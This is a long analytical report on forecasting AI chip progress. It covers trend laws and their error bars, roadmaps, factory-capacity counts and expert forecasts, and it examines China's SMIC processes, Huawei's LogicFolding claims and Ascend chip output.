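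Dally's example covers one task that comes up once per process node, and Nvidia built the tool. It shows that the tool saved 80 person-months, but not that any chip reached customers earlier or performed better. Automating design also doesn't shorten the time a chip spends in the factory. If design takes 18 months and everything after it takes another nine, cutting design to one month shortens the cycle from 27 months to ten. Faster design wouldn't change how often TSMC introduces new nodes.

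The biggest effect may be on specialised chips. Shafiq and Biewer argue that cheaper design makes it worthwhile to build chips that today take too long and cost too much to develop. A company could then afford a new chip for each important model, which would weaken the main objection to hard-wiring.

A real acceleration would have to appear in finished chips. Analysts could track the time between generations and the number of new designs that companies send to factories each year. The clearest sign would be faster improvement between chips made on the same process, compared in the same number format. Nvidia made the H100 and the B200 on versions of one TSMC process, and 16-bit performance per die rose by only 14%. If performance per die rose by 50% between later chips that shared a process, without an increase in power, better design would be the most likely cause. This evidence would arrive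 late, because most chips designed with 2026 tools will go on sale in 2027 and 2028.

### One trend line or a model for each type of chip

Shafiq and Biewer, a chip engineer and a researcher in compute governance, propose replacing the single trend line with a separate scaling model for each type of chip. Analysts would list each type's current bottlenecks in architecture, in design and manufacturing, and in deployment. They would then record the inventions and investments aimed at each bottleneck, and model how fast the chip type would scale if one bottleneck were removed. For Cerebras, one bottleneck is TSMC's capacity to make wafer-scale wiring. For Groq, one is the density and cost of SRAM, and for GPUs, one is low utilisation.

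A list of bottlenecks gives earlier warning than a trend line based on GPU sales. The trend line would show nothing unusual until hard-wired chips had taken a noticeable share of the market. Anyone using the list would have flagged AMD's purchase of Taalas at once, because AMD has the money and factory contracts that Taalas, with 25 employees, lacked.

The proposal would require a lot of expert work on very little data. With six types of chip and three groups of bottlenecks for each, experts would have to keep 18 lists current. Cerebras has released only three generations of chip and Taalas one, so a model of how their chips scale would rest mostly on judgement. Such models could easily be less accurate than the trend line they replace. Shafiq and Biewer concede that GPUs are likely to dominate until 2028 and that extending the GPU trend may not cause large errors before then. They have also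 not yet published the detailed method. A commenter on another version of the proposal, *The case for fine grain monitoring of AI compute advancement*, asked whether existing forecasts already allow for new architectures. To some extent they do, since past growth includes the effects of earlier design changes such as tensor cores.

A compromise that takes less work would be to keep one trend for GPUs and TPUs, weighted by spending, and model other designs separately only if they could raise the compute bought by at least 10% within three years. A design ten times better per dollar would reach that threshold at 1.1% of spending, while one twice as good would need 10%. Cerebras would qualify if its systems took 4% of spending and did 3.5 times as much useful work per dollar. Light-based and reversible processors would not qualify yet, and a yearly check for large orders would be enough to catch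 a change.

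## How hardware progress is forecast, and how well

Most forecasts of AI hardware extend a past trend. Others start from patents, manufacturers' plans, counts of factories and components, or the opinions of experts. Researchers have tested trend extrapolation on thousands of past cases, but there is little evidence of how accurate the other methods are.

### Progress with time or with output

In its general form, Moore's law states that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, ties cost to experience instead. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage:

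**Moore's law: cost = starting cost × e^(−m × years)**

**Wright's law: cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−w)**

A forecast based on Moore's law requires only a series of dated prices. One based on Wright's law also requires production figures and a prediction of future production.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data available up to a past year and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but produced large forecast errors, so they dropped it from the final ranking. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

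The two laws perform similarly because output usually grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, Wright's law also predicts that cost will fall by a steady percentage each year. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors nearly always have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

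The forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law diverge when output growth changes. If cumulative sales of AI compute grow 3.3-fold a year while performance per dollar rises by 49%, the exponent w in Wright's law is ln(1.49) ÷ ln(3.3), or 0.33, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of compute by about 21%. If a memory shortage then slowed the growth of cumulative output to 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law would predict an improvement in performance per dollar of only about 15% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 49%.

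It is hard to tell which of them would be right, because cheaper compute also increases sales. Wartime production offers a better test, since governments ordered weapons whether or not they were getting cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of American military production in the Second World War, which found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If AI chips behave similarly, a slowdown in output would slow progress less than Wright's law implies.

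### How wide the error bars should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks last. If a shortage raises prices this year, the next forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't assume a return to the old trend line. The error of a forecast then has roughly this variance:

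**error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)**

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data. The first term in the brackets reflects future shocks, which add up. The second reflects the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year.

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year is based on about three years of data. Over five years it gives a central forecast of 1.49⁵, or a 7.3-fold gain. If σ is 0.2, so that growth in a typical year is about 20% off the average, the forecast's variance is 0.04 × (5 + 25/3), or 0.53. The standard deviation is then 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of e^0.73, or 2.1, in either direction. The one-standard-deviation range runs from about 3.5-fold to 15-fold, and the outcome has roughly a one-in-three chance of falling outside it.

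Epoch AI's own 90% interval for the same five years is 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold, which includes uncertainty about the past trend but not future shocks. Including both widens the 90% interval to between 2.2-fold and 24-fold.

More years of data help, but they can't remove the effect of future shocks:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with 3 years of data | Range with 15 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
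| 1 | 1.5× | 1.2–1.9× | 1.2–1.8× |
| 5 | 7.3× | 3.5–15× | 4.4–12× |
| 15 | 396× | 59–2,600× | 130–1,200× |

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume a σ of only 0.2. Three years of data are too few to estimate σ reliably, so an analyst has to use estimates from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond estimate 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. They also found that faster-improving technologies improve less steadily, and their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.32 for a technology that improves by 49% a year. With that value, the five-year range widens to between 2.3-fold and 24-fold.

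Shocks also tend to come in runs, with good years following good years. The simple formula doesn't account for this, and it predicted only about half the squared error that Farmer and Lafond observed. Doubling the variance in the original example gives a range of 2.6-fold to 21-fold.

The central forecast is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from only the first and last data points. Applied to Epoch AI's data, their method gives a drift of 40% a year instead of 49%, and a central forecast of a 5.4-fold increase.

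Farmer and Lafond's method has much better evidence behind it than any other. They made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of prices. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, and using more years of data made them smaller. But Farmer and Lafond had first removed 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the full period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out, so the test makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

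Extrapolation has also worked for processors. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the study's prediction intervals. Transistor counts are easier to forecast than performance per dollar, though, since they don't depend on prices.

### Patents and publications

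Forecasters can't fit a trend line to a technology without a measured history, such as light-based processors. For such cases, Singh and colleagues estimate rates of improvement from patents. They sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies, using one classification based on what an invention does and another based on the knowledge it uses. For each technology, they calculated how central its patents are in the network of citations between patents. They converted this centrality into a yearly rate of improvement, using the relationship found in 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured directly. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% a year for one kind of network software.

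Such an estimate adds little for GPUs, which have nearly 20 years of performance data. It could help compare newer designs, but nobody has checked most of the 1,757 rates against measured performance. The method also relies on a classification that the US patent office used only until mid-2015, so a government would have to rebuild the method for recent patents. A rate of improvement also doesn't show how far behind GPUs a technology is now, or whether anyone will manufacture it.

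The American intelligence agencies tried to automate an earlier step, noticing that a technology is emerging. In September 2011 their research agency, IARPA, launched a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition, or FUSE. It was meant to develop automated methods for continuously assessing "technical emergence" from published scientific and patent literature (IARPA, 2011). According to IARPA's *FUSE*, the agency considered the existing process too slow and too dependent on experts in each field. Dewey Murdick, the programme's manager, told Federal News Network that the system looked for indicators of an emerging technology in the world's public scientific, technical and patent literature.

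The programme produced usable tools. *An indicator of technical emergence*, by researchers who took part in it, presents a script that calculates a family of indicators for any chosen topic. But FUSE seems to have no published hit rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the technologies it flagged became important or how many important ones it missed. A fair test would fix a list of flagged technologies in advance, then count the false alarms and misses years later.

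Searching publications could reveal growing research on an AI chip design, but not the design's cost or market share, and companies can keep their best results secret. These searches are better for listing designs to watch than for forecasting the supply of compute.

### Roadmaps and announced chips

The chip industry has long published a shared roadmap, first the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors and now the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. The roadmaps set out the dimensions and technologies that manufacturers expect to need over the following 15 years or so. They are partly plans, because suppliers of machines and materials work towards the same dates.

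The 2022 edition, quoted in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, forecast that the shrinking of the smallest features would "slow down and saturate around 2028". TSMC's later plans are consistent with this. Its A13 node, due in 2029, packs logic only 1.06 times as densely as A14. Chips could still get faster after shrinking ends, since much of the recent gain came from number formats and larger packages.

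Individual companies' roadmaps are more specific but tend to be optimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that such plans often slip but are never unexpectedly beaten. They don't count cases to support this strong claim, but several examples fit. Apple's first phone chip on TSMC's 5-nanometre node reached only 78% of the node's theoretical density. TSMC's A16 node slipped from 2026 to 2027, and Rubin's memory bandwidth was lower than Nvidia had announced. An official can reasonably treat an announced figure as an upper limit and an announced date as the earliest likely one.

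A forecast is also useful only if it specifies the number format. Intel projected in 2022 that chips would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2030. The H100 almost reached that figure in 2022 with 16-bit numbers, though the projection might still have been reasonable for 32-bit numbers.

To turn an announced chip into a forecast, an analyst also has to estimate how quickly buyers will switch to it:

**average performance per dollar = sum of (share of spending × performance per dollar) over all chips**

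Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in their first quarter on sale and 79% a year later. If every Blackwell chip had matched the GB300, which offers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, and every other chip had matched the H100, average performance per dollar would have risen by 27% in the first quarter. In Epoch AI's data, it rose by about 25%. For the end of 2025, the same calculation gives 2.05 times the pre-Blackwell average, while the actual figure was 2.4 times. The calculation uses shares and prices that nobody knew in advance, so it tests the formula more than anyone's ability to forecast.

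If Rubin followed the same path and offered twice the performance per dollar of the chips it replaced, the average would rise by 20% in its first quarter and 79% after a year. The price is the least certain input, and specification sheets don't include it.

### Counting factories and components

A forecast of total supply can start from manufacturing capacity. Analysts expected TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to grow 1.43-fold, from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 a year later. The B300 and Rubin each have two large dies, so a packaging line should be able to make similar numbers of either. Rubin's peak 16-bit performance is 1.78 times the B300's. If every line had switched from B300s to Rubins during the year, monthly output of compute would have grown about 2.5-fold (1.43 × 1.78).

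The switch takes longer than that, and memory or 3-nanometre wafers may run out first, so 2.5-fold is an upper limit for this case. The method works well up to about two years ahead, because any factory that will contribute by then is already under construction. Beyond that, it depends on guesses about future investment.

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s could generate. It then projected this capacity to 2032, assuming that compute would grow 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower-growing of the two limits capacity in the long run, so projected capacity eventually grows 3.4-fold a year.

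The starting point is solid because Epoch AI fitted the model to measured runs, but the growth rate can hardly last until 2032. Growth of 3.4-fold a year compounds to about 1,500-fold over six years. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, better chips would account for a factor of 11, and spending would have to rise about 140-fold. Starting from $60 billion a quarter at the end of 2025, annual spending on chips would reach about $34 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. Even at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated later, annual spending would have to exceed $5 trillion.

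### Expert judgement

Experts can account for developments that don't yet appear in any data series, such as a new design or a planned export ban. But their forecasts often share the same bias. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's *Technology Review* forecast poorly when it picked breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests that the magazine's editors put too much weight on scientific advances, and that steady, rapid improvement in electronic components would be a better sign of which technologies will succeed.

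Experts can also be too cautious. The *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* review describes a 2021 comparison in which the costs of six energy technologies fell faster than both experts and trend models had predicted.

An expert's forecast of AI hardware is easier to check when it is split into factors that can be examined separately than when it is a single growth rate. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra multiplied a threefold gain from better transistors, a sixfold gain from chip designs for deep learning, and a twofold gain each from cheaper development, lower margins and mass production. The product is a 144-fold gain in about 20 years, or 28% a year. Growth since 2023 has been faster, but Cotra called the hardware estimate the least informed part of the forecast and expected progress to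 level off eventually.

Forecasts of spending have a worse record. In 2018, Ryan Carey estimated that the rapid growth in spending on the largest training runs could continue for another 3.5 to 10 years. In 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips had just risen 16-fold in under three years, so the upper end of his range could still prove right.

Recent forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

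Revenue helps pay for chips, so a compute forecast based on these figures would probably have been too low. But the errors all concern the same boom, so they are closer to one mistake than to several independent ones. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. This evidence doesn't show whether people can forecast chip performance.

### Two hardware forecasts against the outcome

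In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu predicted when GPUs would stop getting faster. In data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that the number of cores and transistor size explained 95% of the variation in performance. They extended both trends until each reached a limit, because transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and a core needed a minimum number of transistors. After 1,000 simulations with different limits, they concluded that performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

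The forecast is for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, and its earliest date hasn't arrived, so Rubin's 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵, four times the top of that range, doesn't refute it. The forecast may well prove right and still be of little use to a government, because AI developers rely on tensor cores and lower-precision arithmetic, which it leaves out.

The physical limit is also doubtful. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took transistor sizes from the names of process nodes, which once tracked the smallest transistor dimension well but no longer do, so a limit of 0.7 nanometres may not mean much. They also left out stacked dies, which Nvidia plans for 2028. They forecast only performance. In a reply to readers of *Predicting GPU performance*, the version on the forum LessWrong, they said they had wanted to include price but found it too hard to predict.

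Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast price-performance by comparing complete A100 and H100 servers at their launch prices. They found a 2.1-fold gain in about three years, or 27% a year. They projected that rate over 15 years, which gives about a 38-fold gain, and expected a gain of between 10- and 100-fold by the early 2040s.

So far, the forecast's accuracy depends on the number format used to measure performance. The GB300 arrived about three years after the H100. It has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, and Epoch AI estimates its price at $43,000, against $34,000 for the H100 at release. That is a twofold gain in performance per dollar, or 26% a year, almost exactly as forecast. Measured by TPP, which counts the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, the gain is about 3.1-fold, or 45% a year. This is still within the range of 1.3- to 3.3-fold that the random-walk formula puts around the forecast, given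 three years of data and a σ of 0.2.

Their choice of trend matters more over 15 years. To support the 27%, they cited Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which found a rate of about 26% for top GPUs. It also found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used. At that rate, price-performance would improve about 150-fold in 15 years, four times their central figure.

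### Which method for which horizon

Announced products and factory capacity are the best guide to hardware progress over the next year. Trend lines do badly at this range because progress comes in steps, as new chip generations are released. An analyst who knew Blackwell's release date could have foreseen much of the jump in performance per dollar after mid-2024.

For a five-year forecast, the random walk is the best starting point, because no company announces products that far ahead and the method has tested error bars. It works best with a long series, such as the one Del Sozzo and colleagues compiled for Nvidia's GPUs, provided the analyst treats the introduction of tensor cores as a separate jump. Known factory plans can narrow the range for the first two years, and analysts can check the later years against the spending that the forecast implies. The range that remains is wide enough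 to matter for policy. With a gain of 3.5- to 15-fold, the chips for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, which cost about $845 million in late 2025, would cost between $56 million and $240 million five years later.

A single trend is close to useless for forecasting fifteen years ahead, because the forecast gain ranges from 59-fold to 2,600-fold. Physical limits, such as the one Ho and colleagues estimated, can rule out part of that range. Even if chips were free, the combined cost of chip and electricity would fall only elevenfold, so the central forecast of a 396-fold gain also requires energy efficiency to improve at least 36-fold, unless power becomes cheaper. A government planning for the early 2040s would do better to prepare for several scenarios, including one in which conventional chips stop improving and one in which a different technology replaces them.

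## China's chip industry as a test of monitoring

TSMC and Nvidia publish revenue, inventories and product plans, and most forecasts of chip supply depend on these disclosures. China's chip industry discloses much less. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC, a contract manufacturer in Shanghai, makes chips for it, but neither company publishes how many. Analysts rely on leaks, trade records, Huawei's papers, and chips that they take out of purchased phones and cut open. In October 2025, China put TechInsights, a firm that does such teardowns, on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*.

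| Question | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is SMIC's manufacturing? | Without EUV, it matches an older TSMC process | Measured cross-sections of a phone chip | Yield, cost, and whether large dies work |
| Does Huawei's "Tau scaling law" change the outlook? | Stacking gives 55% more transistors per area and 41% better energy efficiency | Teardowns of a phone chip, and Huawei's power measurements | Whether the gains carry over to AI chips |
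| How many AI chips does Huawei make? | From at most 200,000 to about 800,000 in 2025 | Official testimony, leaks and supply-chain estimates | Yield, stockpiled parts and memory supply |

### SMIC's process without EUV

Export controls keep ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so SMIC prints its chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its best process, N+3, is the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 was used to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026) reported measurements of the same chip by SemiAnalysis' new teardown laboratory and compared it with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6 process.

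N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, and N6 fits 107.7 million. Both figures are weighted averages for two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a storage element called a flip-flop (40%), so the difference between them reflects the processes rather than designers' choices.

SMIC reaches this density by multiplying lines after it has printed them. DUV light can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one pass. To place them closer together, the factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two thin lines in place of one. Doing this twice gives four. Ahmad and Wagner infer from the spacing of the transistor fins that SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart and divides that spacing by four, to 32 nanometres. SMIC also seems to use this quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wires, where TSMC's N6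 needs only double patterning. Every extra round adds steps and cost, and makes small misalignments more harmful.

The lowest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's newest laptop chips. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked, since N+3's transistor density is 38% below that of Intel's densest version. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* misreported the 10% difference in wire spacing as 10% more transistors than Intel's chip, and concluded that SMIC was slowly approaching 3 to 5 nanometres. An official who read only this summary would have wrongly thought that SMIC was ahead of Intel.

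A dense process can also produce chips that are slow and use a lot of power. Apple's small, low-power core is 20% faster at integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does 5.4 times as much work per joule. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's core designs, which Ahmad and Wagner place a few generations behind, so the comparison doesn't show how much is due to the process.

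The teardown doesn't show what share of the chips work. Under the simple yield formula, with 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 66% of dies the size of the Kirin 9030 (140 square millimetres) would work, but only 17% of dies would work at 600 square millimetres, a more typical size for AI chips. SMIC could therefore sell millions of working phone chips made on a process that is still very expensive for AI chips.

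SMIC still has some room to increase transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on par with TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and a possible N+5 with about 164 million and backside power delivery. These are their own projections, based on the layers where SMIC could still tighten the spacing. They expect N+4 to be a harder step than the last one because more layers would need quadruple patterning.

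A Chinese EUV machine would remove much of this difficulty. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

If China took as long as ASML did to go from a first research machine to volume production, it would get there around 2037. The Chinese team can copy a design that is known to work, so it will probably be faster, but a first working chip in 2030 would still be years from mass production. The power of the light source or a record of wafers exposed per day would be better evidence of progress than a first chip.

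Teardowns could help detect EUV only indirectly. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double from quadruple patterning in a cross-section, but they can't tell which light printed a layer. Quadruple patterning left lines of alternating widths in the Kirin 9030, between 21.5 and 24 nanometres. If a later SMIC chip had equally fine lines without the alternating widths, EUV would be a likely explanation.

### The Tau scaling law and LogicFolding

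In May 2026, Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, told a conference that the company would make chips equivalent to 1.4 nanometres by 2031 without EUV. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei is currently about five years behind TSMC, which plans its own 1.4-nanometre chips for 2028.

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) sets out the "Tau scaling law", the theory behind the announcement. Tau (τ) stands for a delay, such as the time a signal takes to cross a circuit. The law measures progress by how much engineers shorten delays at every level, from a transistor to a data centre, instead of by how small they make transistors. *Huawei claims path to 1.4nm-class chips without leading-edge litho* (van Gerven, 2026) summarises critics who say that this describes what the industry already does. The law is almost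 useless as a forecast, because its yearly rate of improvement ranges from 1.3-fold for phones to as much as tenfold for AI. But outsiders can check Huawei's claims about LogicFolding, the technique it derives from the law.

A chip's clock can run only as fast as the slowest path between two flip-flops, and much of the delay on that path comes from the wires. LogicFolding divides a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, so a signal can drop a few micrometres to the other die instead of travelling hundreds of micrometres sideways. To bond the dies, the factory aligns two whole wafers, presses them together and heats them until the copper pads on each side fuse. Huawei's pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 in some of the most advanced stacked chips on sale. According to He, wires on the folded paths became 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter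 in some critical ones.

The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in a folding phone in September 2026 and in the most expensive Mate 90 models in October. Two teardowns followed within weeks. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights that show two dies of 120.65 square millimetres each. With connections spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, dies of this size have room for about 54 million, which is consistent with Huawei's figure of 50 million.

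The second teardown, by the video channel Geekerwan, found that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits and the lower die holds the cache and external connections. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC apparently made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2, though neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed this. The design resembles AMD's processors with a separate cache die, except that the connections between the dies are much denser and each large block spans both dies. In the fastest core, for example, the caches sit directly beneath the circuits that use them.

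So Huawei did ship a folded chip on schedule, but how much logic it stacks on other logic is in dispute. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. The chip still meets Huawei's definition of LogicFolding, which includes memory, but it is weaker evidence for the later plans, which require three or more layers of active circuits. The reported licence suggests that Qualcomm, a competitor, sees some value in the patents, but it could also be licensing them just to avoid a lawsuit.

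### Density and energy claims

Huawei reports a rise from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. It calls this 55%, although the rounded figures give 53.5%. He's paper gives the formula:

**density = 2 ÷ (spacing between transistor gates × height of a standard cell)**

With the 57 and 228 nanometres that Ahmad and Wagner measured in the Kirin 9030, this gives 154 million, almost exactly Huawei's starting figure. Ahmad and Wagner's own method gives 113.4 million for the same process, so Huawei's densities need to be cut by about a quarter to be comparable with theirs.

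Huawei also counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one, which gives 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Counting the area of both gives 119 million, which is lower than the previous chip's density. Huawei's measure is fair for a phone chip, because space in a phone is scarce, but it is misleading for a country short of wafers, because the new chip uses 241 square millimetres of silicon and its predecessor used about 140.

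The target for 2031 has the same problem. The target in He's paper is more than 400 million, or about 295 million after the conversion. Ahmad and Wagner give this converted figure for Huawei's roadmap. They calculate that AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip of 2026, would reach 460 million if both its layers were counted. "1.4-nanometre equivalent" therefore describes a stack of older silicon, and TSMC's customers can stack newer silicon in the same way.

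Huawei's energy claim changed between its papers. The May paper claimed a 41% gain in the efficiency of the main processor core. In September, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) reported that the core used 41% less power for the same benchmark score. That equals 69% more work per joule, whereas a 41% gain in efficiency would reduce power by only 29%. The tests or definitions may have differed, but anyone who quotes "41%" needs to state whether they mean the gain in efficiency or the reduction in power.

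The September paper also makes it possible to see where the savings come from. The power that a circuit uses while it works is roughly:

**power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency**

The main core ran at a 9% lower clock, and its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. These two changes cut power by 39%, which leaves only about 3% for everything else, including the direct effect of shorter wires. Shorter wires also helped indirectly, because they make a circuit faster, and a faster circuit can do the same work at a lower voltage.

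The NPU, the part of the chip that runs neural networks, is closer to an AI chip. Its power fell by 66% at the same computing speed. The clock was 63% lower and the voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which would have cut power by 84% if the circuit had stayed the same. The actual reduction was smaller because Huawei had enlarged the NPU from one big core and two small ones to four big ones. Much of the gain came from spreading the work over more silicon and running it at a lower clock speed. A designer could do the same with a flat chip if it had room for the extra silicon.

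All these power figures come from Huawei, and they compare a slowed-down chip with its predecessor. At full speed, the new NPU does 2.4 times as many operations per second, and its power density rises above the old one's.

### What would confirm the claim for AI chips

LogicFolding will reach AI chips around 2030 with the Ascend 990, according to He's May paper, and TrendForce reports that the July revision kept that date. Until then its share of new AI compute is zero, so it can't be a material change within three years, however well it works in phones. In the meantime, it could reduce the number of AI chips China makes. Each folded phone chip uses about 1.7 times as much silicon as its predecessor, which leaves fewer wafers for Ascend chips if they are made on the same production lines.

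AI chips would also be harder to fold than phone chips. They run at full power for months, and at full power Huawei's stacked circuits get hotter than flat ones. Yield is another obstacle, because bonding whole wafers joins each die to the one opposite, even if one of them is defective. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 49% of pairs of phone-sized dies would work, but less than 3% of pairs of 600-square-millimetre dies. Spare circuits improve these odds, and Huawei claims a yield of nearly 100% "with smart redundancy" for the bonding step. According to 凤凰网, an analyst thinks the yield of the finished phone package may still be low.

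The following observations would help to settle whether LogicFolding matters for AI:

| Observation | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown of a folded Ascend chip | Arithmetic circuits on both dies | Only cache and input/output on the second die |
| Energy per token at full load, against a flat Ascend chip on the same process | At least 29% lower | Lower only when the chip runs slowly |
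| Compute per wafer, counting failed chips | Higher than for flat chips | Lower, because two dies have to work |
| Sales | Large volumes by 2030 | Delays, or small volumes at high prices |

Purchases of bonding machines would give earlier warning than any of these. TechSoda quotes B. W. Yang, a professor in Taiwan, as saying that export controls cover machines that bond single dies to wafers, but that machines that bond whole wafers, mainly from the Austrian company EVG, are easier to get. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and Piotech also supply bonding equipment. Huawei says it chose whole wafers because factories can align them more precisely. Whatever its reason, orders for many more whole-wafer bonding machines than phones require would suggest that folded AI chips are coming.

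### How many AI chips Huawei makes

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The Financial Times had reported in February that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its 910C chips and 300,000 of the older 910B. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated total output for the year at 805,000, four times Kessler's maximum. Bloomberg reported that month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

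The estimates differ partly because some count chips and others count dies. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so the 400,000 chips in the February plan needed 500,000 dies. For the same factory, a count of dies can be up to twice as high as a count of chips.

A larger part probably comes from stockpiles. CSIS and SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained between two and three million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the orders. An official estimating how many dies SMIC could make would leave these out, while an analyst counting finished chips would include them. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each.

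Once the stockpiles run out, output depends on SMIC's yield and on Chinese HBM. The Financial Times put the yield of Ascend dies at about 40% in early 2025, up from 20% a year before. For HBM, SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to make about two million stacks in 2026. To see how much these two inputs matter, suppose that SMIC processes 24,000 wafers a year for the 910C, with about 80 dies on each:

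| Yield | Chips with plenty of HBM | Chips with two million stacks of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 192,000 | 192,000 |
| 40% | 384,000 | 250,000 |
| 60% | 576,000 | 250,000 |

The same factory could thus make from 192,000 to 576,000 chips a year. The table also shows that better yields alone may not help, because HBM supply limits production once yields exceed about 26%.

Ahmad and Wagner took phones apart and found that some versions of the Kirin 9030 carried ordinary CXMT memory, packaged in late 2025. Other makers had reached the same density one generation before the Samsung memory used in the same phone series. CXMT can evidently make fairly modern memory dies in volume, but a phone teardown doesn't show how well it can stack them into HBM.

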